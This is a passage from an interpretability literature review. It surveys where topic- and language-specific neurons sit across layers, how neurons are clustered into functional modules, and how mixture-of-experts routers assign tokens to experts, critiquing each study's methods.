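Chen and colleagues also drew a map with one row per layer and one column per neuron, and added up the attribution scores at each point. For school subjects, visible regions appeared in layers 10 to 15. The neurons for languages were more scattered. They compare the regions to functional areas of the brain, but only the depth of the regions is meaningful, because the neurons within a layer have no natural order. Swapping two neurons together with all their weights would change the map without changing what the model does.

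The concentration in middle layers may not be general. Onami and colleagues used seven tasks, ranging from law exams to translation, and suggest that the concentration depends on the format and content of the input.

Han and colleagues found that the neurons for language, formal, physical and social tasks are concentrated in the same middle and late layers. The domains mostly use different neurons within those layers, so depth alone can't account for the low overlap between them. Only language neurons also appear in early layers. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that the model first parses the text and then reasons about it. (Their chart has a logarithmic scale, so the early group may be much smaller than it looks.)

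*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) reports a similar change with depth in a 32-layer mixture-of-experts model. In the first six layers, the same experts mattered for arithmetic, languages and facts, but in the remaining layers an expert's contribution depended much more on the type of task.

### Languages near the edges

In all three models that Armstrong and colleagues tested, the neurons for Spanish and Chinese were concentrated in the last layers, while those for English and code were spread more evenly across layers. The team gives no such breakdown for school subjects.

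Tang and colleagues had found language neurons near both ends of the network. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Only their own models had gone through it. They propose that this tuning moves the early processing of Spanish or Chinese into neurons that all languages share. But the two teams also used different model families and selection rules.

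The maps in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* suggest that instruction tuning doesn't remove language neurons from the early layers. Nordfors mapped 30 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, some instruction-tuned and some not, and reports the same "sandwich" in all of them. Languages are strongest in the outermost layers, topics further in, and patterns of relations, such as the tipping point, in the middle.

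However, Nordfors doesn't disclose how the maps were made, so nobody else can check what counts as a topic neuron. The maps also scale languages, topics and patterns separately, so they show in which layers topics are strongest, but not whether topics are stronger than languages in any given layer.

Google's Gemma 4 models are an exception. Their sandwich takes up only the first layers, and the rest of the network shows little sign of topics or patterns. Nordfors suspects this is because these models also process images and audio in the same layers. One way to test this would be to compare a text-only model with a copy further trained on images.

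### The depths compared

The last column of this table gives the layer number divided by the number of layers, where a study reports one.

| Study | Model | What was measured | Tokens | Depth of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | 16-layer Wikipedia model | Neurons with semantic patterns | Every position | 0.63–1.0 |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Differences between subjects' lists of active neurons | Last | 0.69 (four layers compared) |
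| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Neurons that contribute to the answer | Scored on the option letter | 0.47–0.56 and about 0.94 |
| Han and colleagues | Six models, 24–123 billion parameters | Neurons with the highest attribution scores | Last | Middle to late; language also early |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Three models, 1.5–7 billion parameters | Neurons most selective for Spanish or Chinese | Average | Last layers |
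| *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* | 30 models | Neurons' shares of language, topic and pattern | Undisclosed | Languages at both ends, patterns in the middle, topics between |
| Doimo and colleagues, five examples | Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B | Match between hidden-state clusters and subjects | Last | 0.09–0.16 |
| Doimo and colleagues, no examples | Llama-3-8B | Match between hidden-state clusters and subjects | Last | Weak and flat up to about 0.4 |

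Most neuron studies find topic specialisation in the middle or later layers, and the hidden-state clusters are the outlier. But hardly any two rows measure the same thing, so differences in method could explain much of the disagreement.

### What the model has to write next

The last layers have to produce the next token, so their neurons may differ between two kinds of text only as much as the next tokens do. Exam questions in law and biology are both answered with an option letter, which would explain why the subjects' neuron lists in Qwen2.5-3B become more alike again in layer 35. Some of Chen and colleagues' common neurons do promote option letters. Spanish and Chinese texts, by contrast, continue with different tokens, and the neurons specific to each language are concentrated in the last layers.

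The same idea fits the Wikipedia model, in which semantic patterns dominated up to the last layer. An article about a television show and one about a military base usually continue with different words, so neurons that predict those words will also tend to respond to topics.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether the lists for law and biology become similar in layer 35 because the model has to produce a letter. A test could give Qwen2.5-3B the same questions Pan and colleagues used, but without the options, and ask for answers in words. If the need to produce a letter is the reason, the lists should then stay more distinct in that layer.

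Several studies of hidden states find topic information late in the network when the model isn't choosing an option letter. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) examined diffusion language models, which fill in missing tokens throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. Classifiers identified topic best at layer 11 of 12 in one model, layer 23 of 28 in another and layer 28 of 32 in a third. They identified sentiment best at somewhat earlier layers. The paper's explanation is that topic depends on many tokens and so needs more processing.

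*Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) used hidden states from a small model to sort newsgroup posts by topic. Purity, the share of posts in a group that belong to the group's most common category, was 0.501 with a middle layer, 0.512 with a later one and 0.520 with the last. These differences are small, but they give no sign that topic information disappears towards the output.

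In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), classifiers identified which task a text belonged to from hidden states averaged over its tokens. Their accuracy rose with depth in two versions of GPT-2 and approached 90% in the last layers of the larger one. Tasks are different from topics, but the result again shows that a late layer can separate kinds of text well.

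The subject clusters that Doimo and colleagues found may have dissolved in late layers only because the last token has to encode the answer. These results are consistent with that explanation.

### Why early clusters and shared neurons can coexist

Pan et al. and Doimo et al. both took their measurements at the last token, but their results for early layers differed. Pan et al. found that the lists of active neurons hardly differed by subject, while Doimo et al. found that the hidden states of prompts with examples formed almost pure subject clusters.

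In the first layers, the last token's hidden state still consists mostly of that token's own vector. Exam prompts often end in the same token, so early neurons receive nearly the same input at that position whatever the question is about, and the same neurons rank highest for every subject. Averaging activations over the question's words might give a different result, because early neurons respond to particular words, and "mitosis" is much more common in biology than in law.

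Clustering can detect differences that are too small to affect the ranking. For example, a neuron with an activation of 5.00 on law prompts and 5.05 on biology prompts would be near the top of both lists. But if its activation varies by only about 0.01 between prompts on the same subject, the gap of 0.05 separates the two subjects completely. The same applies to hidden states, because distance-based clustering is unaffected by whatever all the points have in common.

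Doimo and colleagues' measurements of intrinsic dimension fit this explanation. After the first attention block of Llama-3-8B, the hidden states varied in only about 2.5 directions. With so little other variation, a small difference between subjects would be easy to see.

The intrinsic dimension had risen to about 14 by layer 16 for prompts without examples. Each block adds its output to the hidden state, so a difference between subjects can stay the same size while other differences grow. Suppose two subjects differ by 4 in one direction from layer 4 onwards, which adds 16 to the squared distance between their texts. If everything else contributes 20 in layer 4 and 200 in layer 20, the subject difference increases the squared distance by 80% in layer 4 but by only 8% in layer 20. The clusters would become less distinct, although a neuron in layer 20 could still use that direction to respond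 strongly to the subject.

Hidden states also contain what all the earlier layers added, so they give classifiers more information than the output of a single layer. A topic can therefore be easy to detect in the hidden state at a layer whose own neurons contribute nothing to it. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) compared classifiers that used hidden states, feed-forward outputs or attention weights, and hidden states worked best in almost every model, though these classifiers weren't looking for topics.

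Examples in the prompt also account for part of the gap. With one or two examples instead of five, the match between clusters and subjects in Llama-3-8B peaked between layers 3 and 9, and without examples it had no early peak. The very early peak is therefore better evidence about prompts with examples than about single questions.

Han and colleagues could check whether examples have a similar effect on neurons. Ten of their physical and social tasks have two solved examples in the prompt, and the other eight do not. If examples speed up processing, the neurons for those ten tasks should be in earlier layers than those for the other eight.

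### Neurons that contribute at the last token

Han and colleagues' method makes early neurons hard to select because it calculates attribution scores only at the last token. One of their physical tasks asks whether a surface absorbs or reflects light, and the altered prompt replaces charcoal with a steel blade. An early neuron might respond to charcoal at the word itself, and attention could then carry the information to the end of the prompt, but the neuron would not receive a score for this. To be selected, a neuron has to be in a layer where the information about charcoal has already reached the last token.

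In some of the language tasks, the word that changes is the last word of the prompt. For example, "Some customers know these" should be followed by "men", but "Some customers know this" should be followed by "man". Because the last token differs, even neurons in the first layer can have different activations. By contrast, the prompts for the sums 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 both end in an equals sign, so only attention can carry the difference to the last token. The language neurons in early layers may therefore reflect the position of the changed word rather than an early stage of parsing.

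Han and colleagues already have the data to test this. In another of their tasks, the prompt ends with an adjective after the altered word, as in "All guests had broken these bad", where the answer is "dishes". The grammar is the same, but the last token no longer changes. If early neurons are just as common for this task, the parsing explanation would look much stronger.

*Selective Neuron Amplification in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found yet another set of depths by amplifying neurons. Amplification worked best at layer 8 for arithmetic, 10 for logic, 21 for poetry and 22 for code, regardless of problem difficulty. The large gap between arithmetic and code is surprising, since Han and colleagues found that the two share many neurons. However, a model could use the same neurons for both tasks but benefit most from amplifying different ones.

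In Pan and colleagues' experiment, too, amplification worked best in a different layer from the one with the clearest subject blocks. Amplifying a subject's most active neurons raised accuracy most in layer 18, by 1.17 percentage points. That is only about 14 more correct answers on roughly 1,200 validation questions, and the best of 36 layers would probably show some gain by chance alone.

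## Grouping neurons without topic labels

Almost every study so far started with domains the researchers chose, such as law or social reasoning, and then looked for matching neurons. Because a model's neurons might be organized in ways nobody thought to test, some researchers group the neurons first, without topic labels, and then check whether the groups match topics or functions.

To group neurons without topic labels, researchers need some measure of which neurons belong together. They can compare incoming weights, because neurons with similar incoming weights respond to similar hidden states and should be active at the same time. Or they can run the model on many texts and record which neurons are active together. Comparing weights requires no texts, whereas the results of the second method depend on which texts the researchers use.

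### Splitting a layer into equal groups

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, developed the procedure that most of the later studies adopted. Their practical aim was speed, since a computer could skip the groups that a token doesn't need. They worked mainly with T5, a family of Google models with the older feed-forward design, in which inactive neurons are at exactly zero. Starting from the weights, the procedure has five steps:

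1. Choose a group size. The team chose 32, which divides the 4,096 neurons in a layer of T5-Large into 128 groups. Smaller groups make it slower to pick the right ones, and larger groups contain more inactive neurons.
2. Treat each neuron's incoming weights as a point in space, and place 128 provisional centres among the points.
3. Assign the neurons to centres so that distances stay short and every centre gets exactly 32. (Ordinary k-means clustering sends each neuron to its nearest centre, so group sizes vary.)
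4. Move each centre to the average of its neurons, and repeat step 3 until the groups settle.
5. Reorder the neurons so that each group sits together, which doesn't change the layer's output.

The team instead started from activity, replacing steps 2 to 4 with a graph that links every pair of neurons. A link's strength is the product of the two neurons' activations, summed over all inputs on which both are active. If two neurons have activations of 2 and 3 on one input and 1 and 4 on another, their link has a strength of 6 + 4 = 10. An algorithm then divides the graph into groups of equal size, keeping strong links inside them.

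Gated models have two matrices of incoming weights, W_gate and W_up. *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) clusters the rows of W_gate and ignores W_up. It therefore puts two neurons with the same gate weights but opposite W_up weights in the same group, although their activations have opposite signs.

This procedure returns groups for any layer, whether or not the layer has real divisions. *MoEfication* treats the success of the converted models as evidence that the divisions are real. On a reading test made of school exam questions, T5-Large scored 81.3%. When the team kept only the 20% of groups with the highest total activation for each input, it scored 80.9% with groups based on weights and 80.8% with groups based on activity, but it also scored 80.0% with random groups. For most inputs, fewer than 5% of the neurons in T5-Large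 were active, so a fifth of the groups could preserve most of the important activity even if the groups were random. The groups based on weights or activity had a clearer advantage over random groups when a small network predicted which groups to keep (79% against 75%).

### Whether the groups have functions

*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports the first systematic test of what such groups do. It defines 576 narrow abilities. Of these, 529 are semantic abilities (distinguishing two senses of a word), 39 are knowledge abilities (telling true statements of one type from false ones), and eight are task abilities taken from standard language tests, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

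For each ability, the team recorded every neuron's highest activation in each text and used average precision to measure how well this value separated the two kinds of text. They classed the top 1% of neurons in each layer as specialists. They then split each layer of T5 into 16 groups of neurons and checked whether the specialists were concentrated in a few of them.

Suppose a layer has 3,200 neurons, split into 16 groups of 200. Each ability has 32 specialists, so an average group contains two per ability, or a total of 78 across the 39 knowledge abilities. Zhang and colleagues called a group functional if scattering the specialists at random would produce a total as high as the group's less than once in a thousand cases. The table gives the share of T5's groups that were functional.

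| Kind of ability | Random groups | *MoEfication* groups |
|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 25.2% | 33.8% |
| Facts | 6.1% | 21.4% |
| Tasks | 0.7% | 12.0% |

A quarter of the random groups passed the test for word senses, though almost none should pass a test this strict. The test assumes that the specialists for different abilities are scattered independently, but one neuron can be a specialist for many word senses, so a random group that contains a few such neurons passes easily. The difference between the columns is a fairer measure, and for word senses it is less than nine points.

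To test whether the groups affect performance, Zhang and colleagues split each layer into 96 groups and added random noise to the groups in the last four layers that scored best on four task collections. Disturbing 10% of the groups in these layers, about 3% of the model's total, cut average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about the level of guessing. Once the disturbed share exceeded 6%, disturbing whole groups lowered accuracy more than disturbing the same number of top-scoring individual neurons. They conclude that neurons within a group work together, but duplication could also explain the difference. Neurons in a group tend to respond to the same inputs, so disturbing the whole group also disturbs any near-copies that could have replaced a top-scoring neuron.

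The team chose the groups for tasks and measured the damage only on tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that a group serves only one function. Accuracy also fell on five collections that the team hadn't used to choose the groups. These groups may therefore be useful for classifying text in general.

Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, used groups of this kind as experts during further training. They split the neurons in one or two late layers into 64 groups by their incoming weights. For each token, they scored each group by multiplying the hidden state by the group's average incoming weights, then ran only the 16 or 32 highest-scoring groups.

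This raised the average score on eight language tests from 84.4 to 85.1 for BERT-Large and from 84.6 to 85.5 for GPT2-XL, compared with the same training without groups. Llama2-7B rose from 47.0% to 47.6% on MMLU and Llama-30B from 56.2% to 57.1%, though each Llama result comes from a single run. The improvement remained when the team merged the groups back into an ordinary layer after training, but splitting the layer only after training didn't help. The gains are therefore evidence about how the models learn, not about which groups they need to answer a question. Qiu and colleagues suggest that skipping groups prevents interference from neurons that would hinder the new task.

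The active groups differed between the eight tasks, though Group 33 was active for all of them. Group 19 was active mostly for one test of whether two questions mean the same thing and one test of whether a sentence follows from another. It was rarely active for two other tests that are almost the same but use different texts. So its activity doesn't seem to depend on the kind of task, and could instead reflect the style of the texts.

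### Groups and kinds of text

In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) came closer to studying topics by comparing groups of neurons with neurons selected for particular kinds of text. In Mistral 7B, they divided each neuron's average absolute activation on one text collection by its average on general text. (The formula in their paper inverts this ratio, probably because of a misprint.) They then removed the highest-scoring neurons until the model's next-token accuracy on that collection fell by 20%. This took 3.4% of the neurons on average, but the number varied widely between collections.

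Removing the neurons for biology texts left the model with 85% of its original accuracy on high-school biology questions and 97% on high-school chemistry. Removing the neurons for medical articles left only 65% on professional medicine, while removing those for court opinions had little effect on law questions. Removing the neurons for patents reduced high-school chemistry accuracy more (to 70% of the original) than removing those for chemistry texts did (to 86%). These differences may partly reflect the sizes of the sets, since some contain more neurons than others.

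Strangely, removing the neurons for a collection of philosophy papers cut accuracy on European Parliament debates to 44%, a far larger drop than removing the debates' own neurons caused. The debates are in many languages, and the philosophy papers may be in several too, so the neurons they share could respond to particular languages rather than topics.

Pochinkov and colleagues then split each layer's neurons into 128 equal-sized groups by their incoming weights and checked whether the neurons selected for a text collection fell into a few of those groups. Their measure is 0.5 if the selected neurons are spread evenly across the groups and 1 if they are all in one group. Random scattering would give about 0.64, because there are only about four selected neurons per group on average, so the counts would vary by chance. The selected neurons matched the groups more closely in early and late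 layers than in middle layers.

That is a problem for finding topic modules this way, since most neuron studies place topic specialisation in the middle or later layers. Narrow neurons could be the reason. A neuron for "habeas corpus" and one for "negligence" both help with legal text, but they respond to different things, so their incoming weights need not be similar.

### Grouping neurons and texts together

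*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts neurons and texts into modules at the same time. Each module pairs a set of neurons, from any layer, with a set of texts that activate them. Every neuron and every text belongs to exactly one module.

They average each neuron's absolute activation over a text, then rescale the averages so that each neuron has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across texts. A neuron that is highly active on everything therefore gains no advantage. The method looks for the division with the highest score:

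score = ξ × B

B = K / (1/(n₁t₁) + 1/(n₂t₂) + … + 1/(n_K t_K))

Here ξ is the average rescaled activation over all pairs of a neuron and a text in the same module, K is the number of modules, and module k has n_k neurons and t_k texts. B is higher when the modules are closer in size. With 100 neurons, 100 texts and two modules, an even split gives B = 2,500. If one module has 80 neurons and 80 texts and the other has 20 of each, B falls to 753, so ξ would have to be more than three times as high to compensate.

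The algorithm starts from a rough clustering. It tries each neuron in every module and keeps the best placement, then does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until nothing moves. Because it moves only one item at a time, it may not find the best possible division.

The team used three Qwen2.5 models and instructions from seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. The table compares their method with k-means in the 7B model. The balance columns give B as a share of its maximum, calculated from the model's 530,432 neurons and the 7,000 texts. Accuracy is how often a linear classifier correctly predicted a text's category from the average activation of each module.

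| Modules | ξ, k-means | ξ, Yu | Balance, k-means | Balance, Yu | Accuracy, k-means | Accuracy, Yu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 50% | 98% | 51.2% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 55% | 97% | 70.7% | 75.4% |
| 15 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 16% | 96% | 79.1% | 82.4% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 5% | 96% | 79.3% | 81.8% |

The method also beat four other clustering algorithms. Its lead on ξ and B is expected because it optimises their product and the others don't. The classifier is a more independent test, but the lead shrinks to two or three points there with 20 modules. The team doesn't report comparing the method with random groups of neurons, which might also do well because code, translations and stories differ in almost every token.

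To name the modules, the team asked a language model what the texts that most strongly activated each module had in common. With five modules, Qwen2.5-3B had one each for role-playing, information retrieval, non-English text, writing, and mathematics with code. Most of these are kinds of request rather than topics. With more modules, the labels became narrower. A module for algorithmic programming at K = 10 was replaced by modules for debugging and system software at K = 20, and writing was split into creative, formal and professional writing.

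Yu and colleagues call this a hierarchy. But each value of K uses a separate run, and similar labels don't show that the neurons in the smaller modules came from the larger one. Counting how many of the debugging module's neurons were also in the programming module would test this.

The modules also differed in depth. Information retrieval was concentrated in early layers, while mathematics and code drew more on later ones. One of the non-English modules had most of its neurons near the first and last layers, as in the "sandwich" pattern that Nordfors describes.

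"Decoupled" overstates the study's results. The method doesn't allow modules to overlap, so their separateness is an assumption, not a finding. Yu and colleagues also didn't silence any module, so it is unknown whether removing the programming neurons would harm programming more than it would harm writing.

### Communities in a network

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, let the number and size of the groups vary. Their "modules" are whole weight matrices, such as W_gate in layer 12, in Llama 2 and two models derived from it. They asked GPT-3.5 which of 53 cognitive skills each question in 174 multiple-choice tests required. They then pruned the model separately for each test and recorded how much of each matrix remained. To calculate the strength of the link between a skill and a matrix, they multiplied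 the number of questions in each test that need the skill by the matrix's importance for that test, then summed the results over all tests.

Two skills count as related if they depend on the same matrices. An algorithm searched the resulting network of skills for densely linked communities. These communities matched four categories from cognitive science (memory, executive function, language and social cognition) no better than chance, with an adjusted Rand index between about −0.05 and 0.08.

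Training only the matrices in the community that matched a test's skills changed their weights more than other training did, but raised accuracy no more than training randomly selected matrices. Training all the matrices worked best. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that skills are spread across the model.

That conclusion may be right, but the method could hardly have reached a different one about neurons. All the neurons in a layer share the same three matrices, so two skills that use entirely different neurons in one layer look identical to the method. Han and colleagues did find domains that use different neurons in the same layers. The network also depends on GPT-3.5's labels. If GPT-3.5 assigns reasoning and working memory to the same questions, the two skills get similar links regardless of what happens inside the model.

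Researchers find much smaller groups when they select neurons by their effect on the next token. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and kept the five neurons in each layer with the highest attribution scores. They linked neurons that appeared together far more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then searched the resulting network for communities of up to 128 neurons.

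They then tested the communities on new prompts. Six neurons in six layers make the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Silencing these neurons changed most predictions substantially. Most predictions changed very little when they instead silenced all the other neurons in those layers' feed-forward blocks, except four that matter for many prompts. Few groups of neurons in this literature have passed both tests.

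The functions of other communities include choosing between "is" and "are" after "there", closing brackets, copying a name from earlier in the text and multiplying numbers. None of the 13 example communities in the paper's overview corresponds to a subject like law or biology. The method may be poorly suited to finding topic communities, because a topic makes many words slightly more likely, while the method selects the five neurons in each layer with the largest effect on a single word. The communities also explain only part of what the model does. They accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%.

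### How the number, size and texts shape the groups

| Study | What it groups | Number of groups | Sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Neurons in one layer | 16 or 96 | Equal |
| Qiu and colleagues | Neurons in one layer | 64 or 256 | Equal |
| Pochinkov and colleagues | Neurons in one layer | 128 | Equal |
| Yu and colleagues | Neurons in all layers | 5 to 20 | Nearly equal |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Weight matrices | Set by the algorithm | Free |
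| Shilov and colleagues | Neurons in 30 of 32 layers | Thousands | Free, up to 128 |

Yu and colleagues' method, when set to 20 modules, puts about 26,500 of the 7B model's neurons in each module. Many of the communities that Shilov and colleagues found have fewer than ten neurons. The same model could have both a module for writing and a community for "an", since one module may contain many communities. Shilov and colleagues searched at six levels of detail and pooled the results because no single level suited every function.

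Requiring groups to be the same size can hide a real module. Suppose 20 neurons in a layer of 1,000 serve only law. If the algorithm has to make ten groups of 100, any group that includes some of them also includes at least 80 other neurons, and silencing it will hurt performance on other subjects too. A subject with 300 neurons would be spread across at least three groups, and silencing one may have little effect if the others can compensate. Zhang and colleagues name equal sizes as a limitation and suggest that modules might also contain smaller modules.

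Methods based on activity depend just as much on the choice of texts. Yu and colleagues kept only instructions that clearly belonged to one of their seven categories, and took the same number from each. The algorithm did not use the labels, but this selection removed mixed cases that would have made the groups less distinct. The categories also combined science, literature, geography and law under "knowledge", so the study provides little evidence about whether a model separates these subjects.

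Running the same method on exam questions that are all in English and share one format would better test whether the modules reflect topic. If the modules matched subjects, researchers could silence each one and measure how much performance drops on every subject. Modules that instead matched question length or the need for a calculation would suggest that the model's main divisions are not by subject, at least for texts of this kind.

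## Models built from separate experts

In the last section, researchers used algorithms to group neurons after training. A mixture-of-experts model has groups from the start, because its designers split each feed-forward layer into experts. Each token passes through only a few of them. These experts are an obvious place to look for specialization by subject.

### How a router chooses experts

Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, has eight experts in each layer. Each expert is a complete feed-forward block with 14,336 neurons. As Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mixtral of Experts*, a router multiplies the token's hidden state by a learned matrix, which gives each expert a score. The two experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs:

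y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x)

The weights g₁ and g₂ depend on the two scores and add up to 1. With scores of 2 and 1, for example, they are 0.73 and 0.27. The router chooses experts separately for every token in every layer, so a single sentence can pass through all eight experts. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token, which is the main reason for the design.

An expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so it could become good at one kind of text. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes the common expectation that one expert handles medical text, another mathematics and another storytelling. However, many developers add a penalty during training to stop the router from sending everything to a few experts. If each training batch contains text on only a few subjects, this penalty pushes the router to spread each subject across all the experts.

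### Three reports from 2024

Jiang and colleagues ran texts from The Pile, a large collection with labelled sources, through Mixtral and recorded which experts the router chose in the first, middle and last layers. Physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers went to the eight experts in very similar proportions. Only a set of computer-generated mathematics problems had a slightly different distribution. Form seemed to affect the router's choices more than topic did, since the indentation in computer code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers.

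*OpenMoE* (2024) reports that routing in its model depended mainly on the token. The ending "ed" went to the same few experts in "preferred" as in "led", and one expert received "have", "has" and "had". Another received a large share of code and mathematics, but apparently because it handled equals signs and line breaks. Most experts did not specialise in books, code or web text. Natural languages were the clearest exception. Japanese and Korean tended to go to one expert, and both forms of written Chinese to two others.

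*OLMoE* (2024) found strong domain preferences in a third model. It measured the share of a domain's tokens that went to each expert, which would be 12.5% if the router distributed tokens evenly. One expert in the first layer received nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv, an archive of scientific papers, while general web text was spread much more evenly. The measure doesn't show what else that expert received, so it may also have processed other kinds of text. When *OLMoE* applied the same measure to Mixtral, every expert received close to an even share.

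| Model | Experts per layer | Experts per token | Built from an ordinary model | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 8 | 2 | Probably | No clear pattern by topic |
| OpenMoE | 32 | 2 | No | Routing by token |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | No | Preferences for some domains |

Mixtral and OLMoE gave different results on the same test, so method alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Both *OpenMoE* and *OLMoE* suggest that Mixtral's experts began as copies of the feed-forward blocks in an earlier model, Mistral 7B, and stayed similar. The number of experts could also matter, since eight large experts have less room to specialize than 64 small ones.

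Routing one token at a time may discourage experts from specialising by topic. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) found weak topic specialisation when the router instead sent a whole text to the same experts.

More recent models also differ in how much their experts specialise by language. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how heavily two models used each expert for Hebrew and English. The difference between the languages exceeded a small threshold for 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

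### Routing follows the hidden state

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that experts specialise only because hidden states differ. A router is just a matrix P, so two similar hidden states must receive similar scores:

|Ph₁ − Ph₂| ≤ ‖P‖ × |h₁ − h₂|

Here ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which P can stretch a vector. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter version of this bound and find the expected pattern in the middle layers of five models.

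Similar routing doesn't imply similar hidden states. A router that ignores the third entry of the hidden state gives (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 50) identical scores, even though they are far apart. Plots from Wang and colleagues show dissimilar states that use similar experts, although they call similarity between hidden states both necessary and sufficient for similar routing. Similar states may also select slightly different sets of experts, because a tiny change in scores can swap the last expert selected for the next one down.

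This account is compatible with specialisation by subject. If hidden states for legal texts resemble one another, the router will tend to send them to the same experts. Wang and colleagues found that hidden states were less similar between a mathematics collection and a general web collection than within either one, which would explain why different domains often use different experts.

Routing in OpenMoE depended almost entirely on the token, but context also affected it in two other models. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the word "apple" used much the same experts in everyday and programming texts, but the overlap fell in later layers. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) found that a colon took different routes through Qwen3-30B-A3B depending on whether it introduced a phrase, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code. Wang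 and colleagues suspect that OpenMoE routed by token because it had too little training. The model was weak, scoring about 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

Routing can also hide differences in topic. In its late layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to read an exam question as to read a passage about Wimbledon. Its routing for the two diverged once it began to answer the question. Wang and colleagues suggest that the late layers were preparing the standard opening of an answer, which is the same for any prompt. A study that records only the prompt could miss differences that appear while the model writes.

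### What a single expert does

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used a language model to label hundreds of experts from texts on which each expert was highly active. They propose that experts specialise in narrow tasks. For example, an expert that seems to specialise in LaTeX, a typesetting language, may actually specialise in closing LaTeX brackets.

They also found that a single neuron in an expert often identifies a concept better than any single neuron in an ordinary model. The comparison favours models with experts, however, because the team searched every layer and expert for the best result. OLMoE has 1,024 experts across its 16 layers, whereas an ordinary model has only one feed-forward block per layer.

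Lasy and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about whole experts. They think each expert handles several narrow and largely unrelated topics. For each expert in one late layer each of OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, they found the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They sorted descriptions of all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into 11 groups on average. Random features would fall into about 17, and the features of an expert with a single coherent domain would fall into one.

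Expecting an expert's features to fall into one group may be too strict, since an expert for medicine could reasonably cover separate groups for anatomy, drugs and symptoms. Still, the features are more varied than a narrow specialism would allow, though less varied than would be expected by chance. Lasy and colleagues argue that unrelated topics can share an expert with little interference because they rarely occur together. They also repeated the test on The Pile, and again the experts received text from its different sources in roughly the same proportions as in the whole collection.

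Both teams could be right. Herbst and colleagues point out that an expert can receive a token and have almost no effect on it. An expert could therefore receive many kinds of text but strongly affect only a few.

*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) offers some support for each view. It used GPT-5.5 to label each of the 128 experts in one layer from its typical words, then sort the experts into 11 domains. Three domains (text form, language, and entities and identifiers) were not subjects, and they contained 36 experts. The other 92 experts were placed under subjects, but this may overstate their coherence because each expert had to go into one domain, even if its label covered two. For example, one expert's label was "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", which seems to cover two unrelated subjects.

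### Neurons inside the experts

Zhou and colleagues think the dispute persists partly because researchers compare whole experts, when domains may differ in which neurons they use inside those experts. They score each neuron by its total contribution to a set of texts:

score = √(sum over tokens of (routing weight × activation)²) × length of output vector

An expert's routing weight is zero for tokens the router sends elsewhere. Suppose an expert receives two tokens with a weight of 0.5 each, and one of its neurons has activations of 4 and 2. The neuron's weighted activations are 2 and 1, and the square root of the sum of their squares is about 2.24. If the neuron's output vector has a length of 0.5, its score is 2.24 × 0.5 = 1.12.

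The team used nine groups of 128 documents. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had a free-text group and a multiple-choice group, while code had only a free-text group. The team selected the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in every layer, so the overlap expected by chance is also 6.25%. The table shows how much the selected sets overlap between two halves of the same group and between different groups. The last two columns repeat the comparison using only tokens that occur in every group.

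| Model | Same group | Different groups | Same group, shared tokens | Different groups, shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66% | 16% | 72% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 20% | 73% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66% | 19% | 73% | 30% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70% | 19% | 75% | 33% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 58% | 15% | 74% | 36% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 74% | 24% | 86% | 48% |

Two halves of the same group might share neurons merely because the router sends them to the same experts. To check this, Zhou and colleagues kept the number of selected neurons in each expert fixed and calculated the overlap if those neurons were random:

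expected overlap = (c₁c₁′ + c₂c₂′ + …) / (N × k)

Here c and c′ are the numbers of neurons that the two halves select from an expert, N is the number of neurons per expert, and k is the size of each set. Suppose a layer has two experts with 100 neurons each, and each half selects 50 neurons from the first and 10 from the second. The expected overlap is (2,500 + 100)/6,000, or 43%, compared with 30% for neurons chosen at random from the whole layer.

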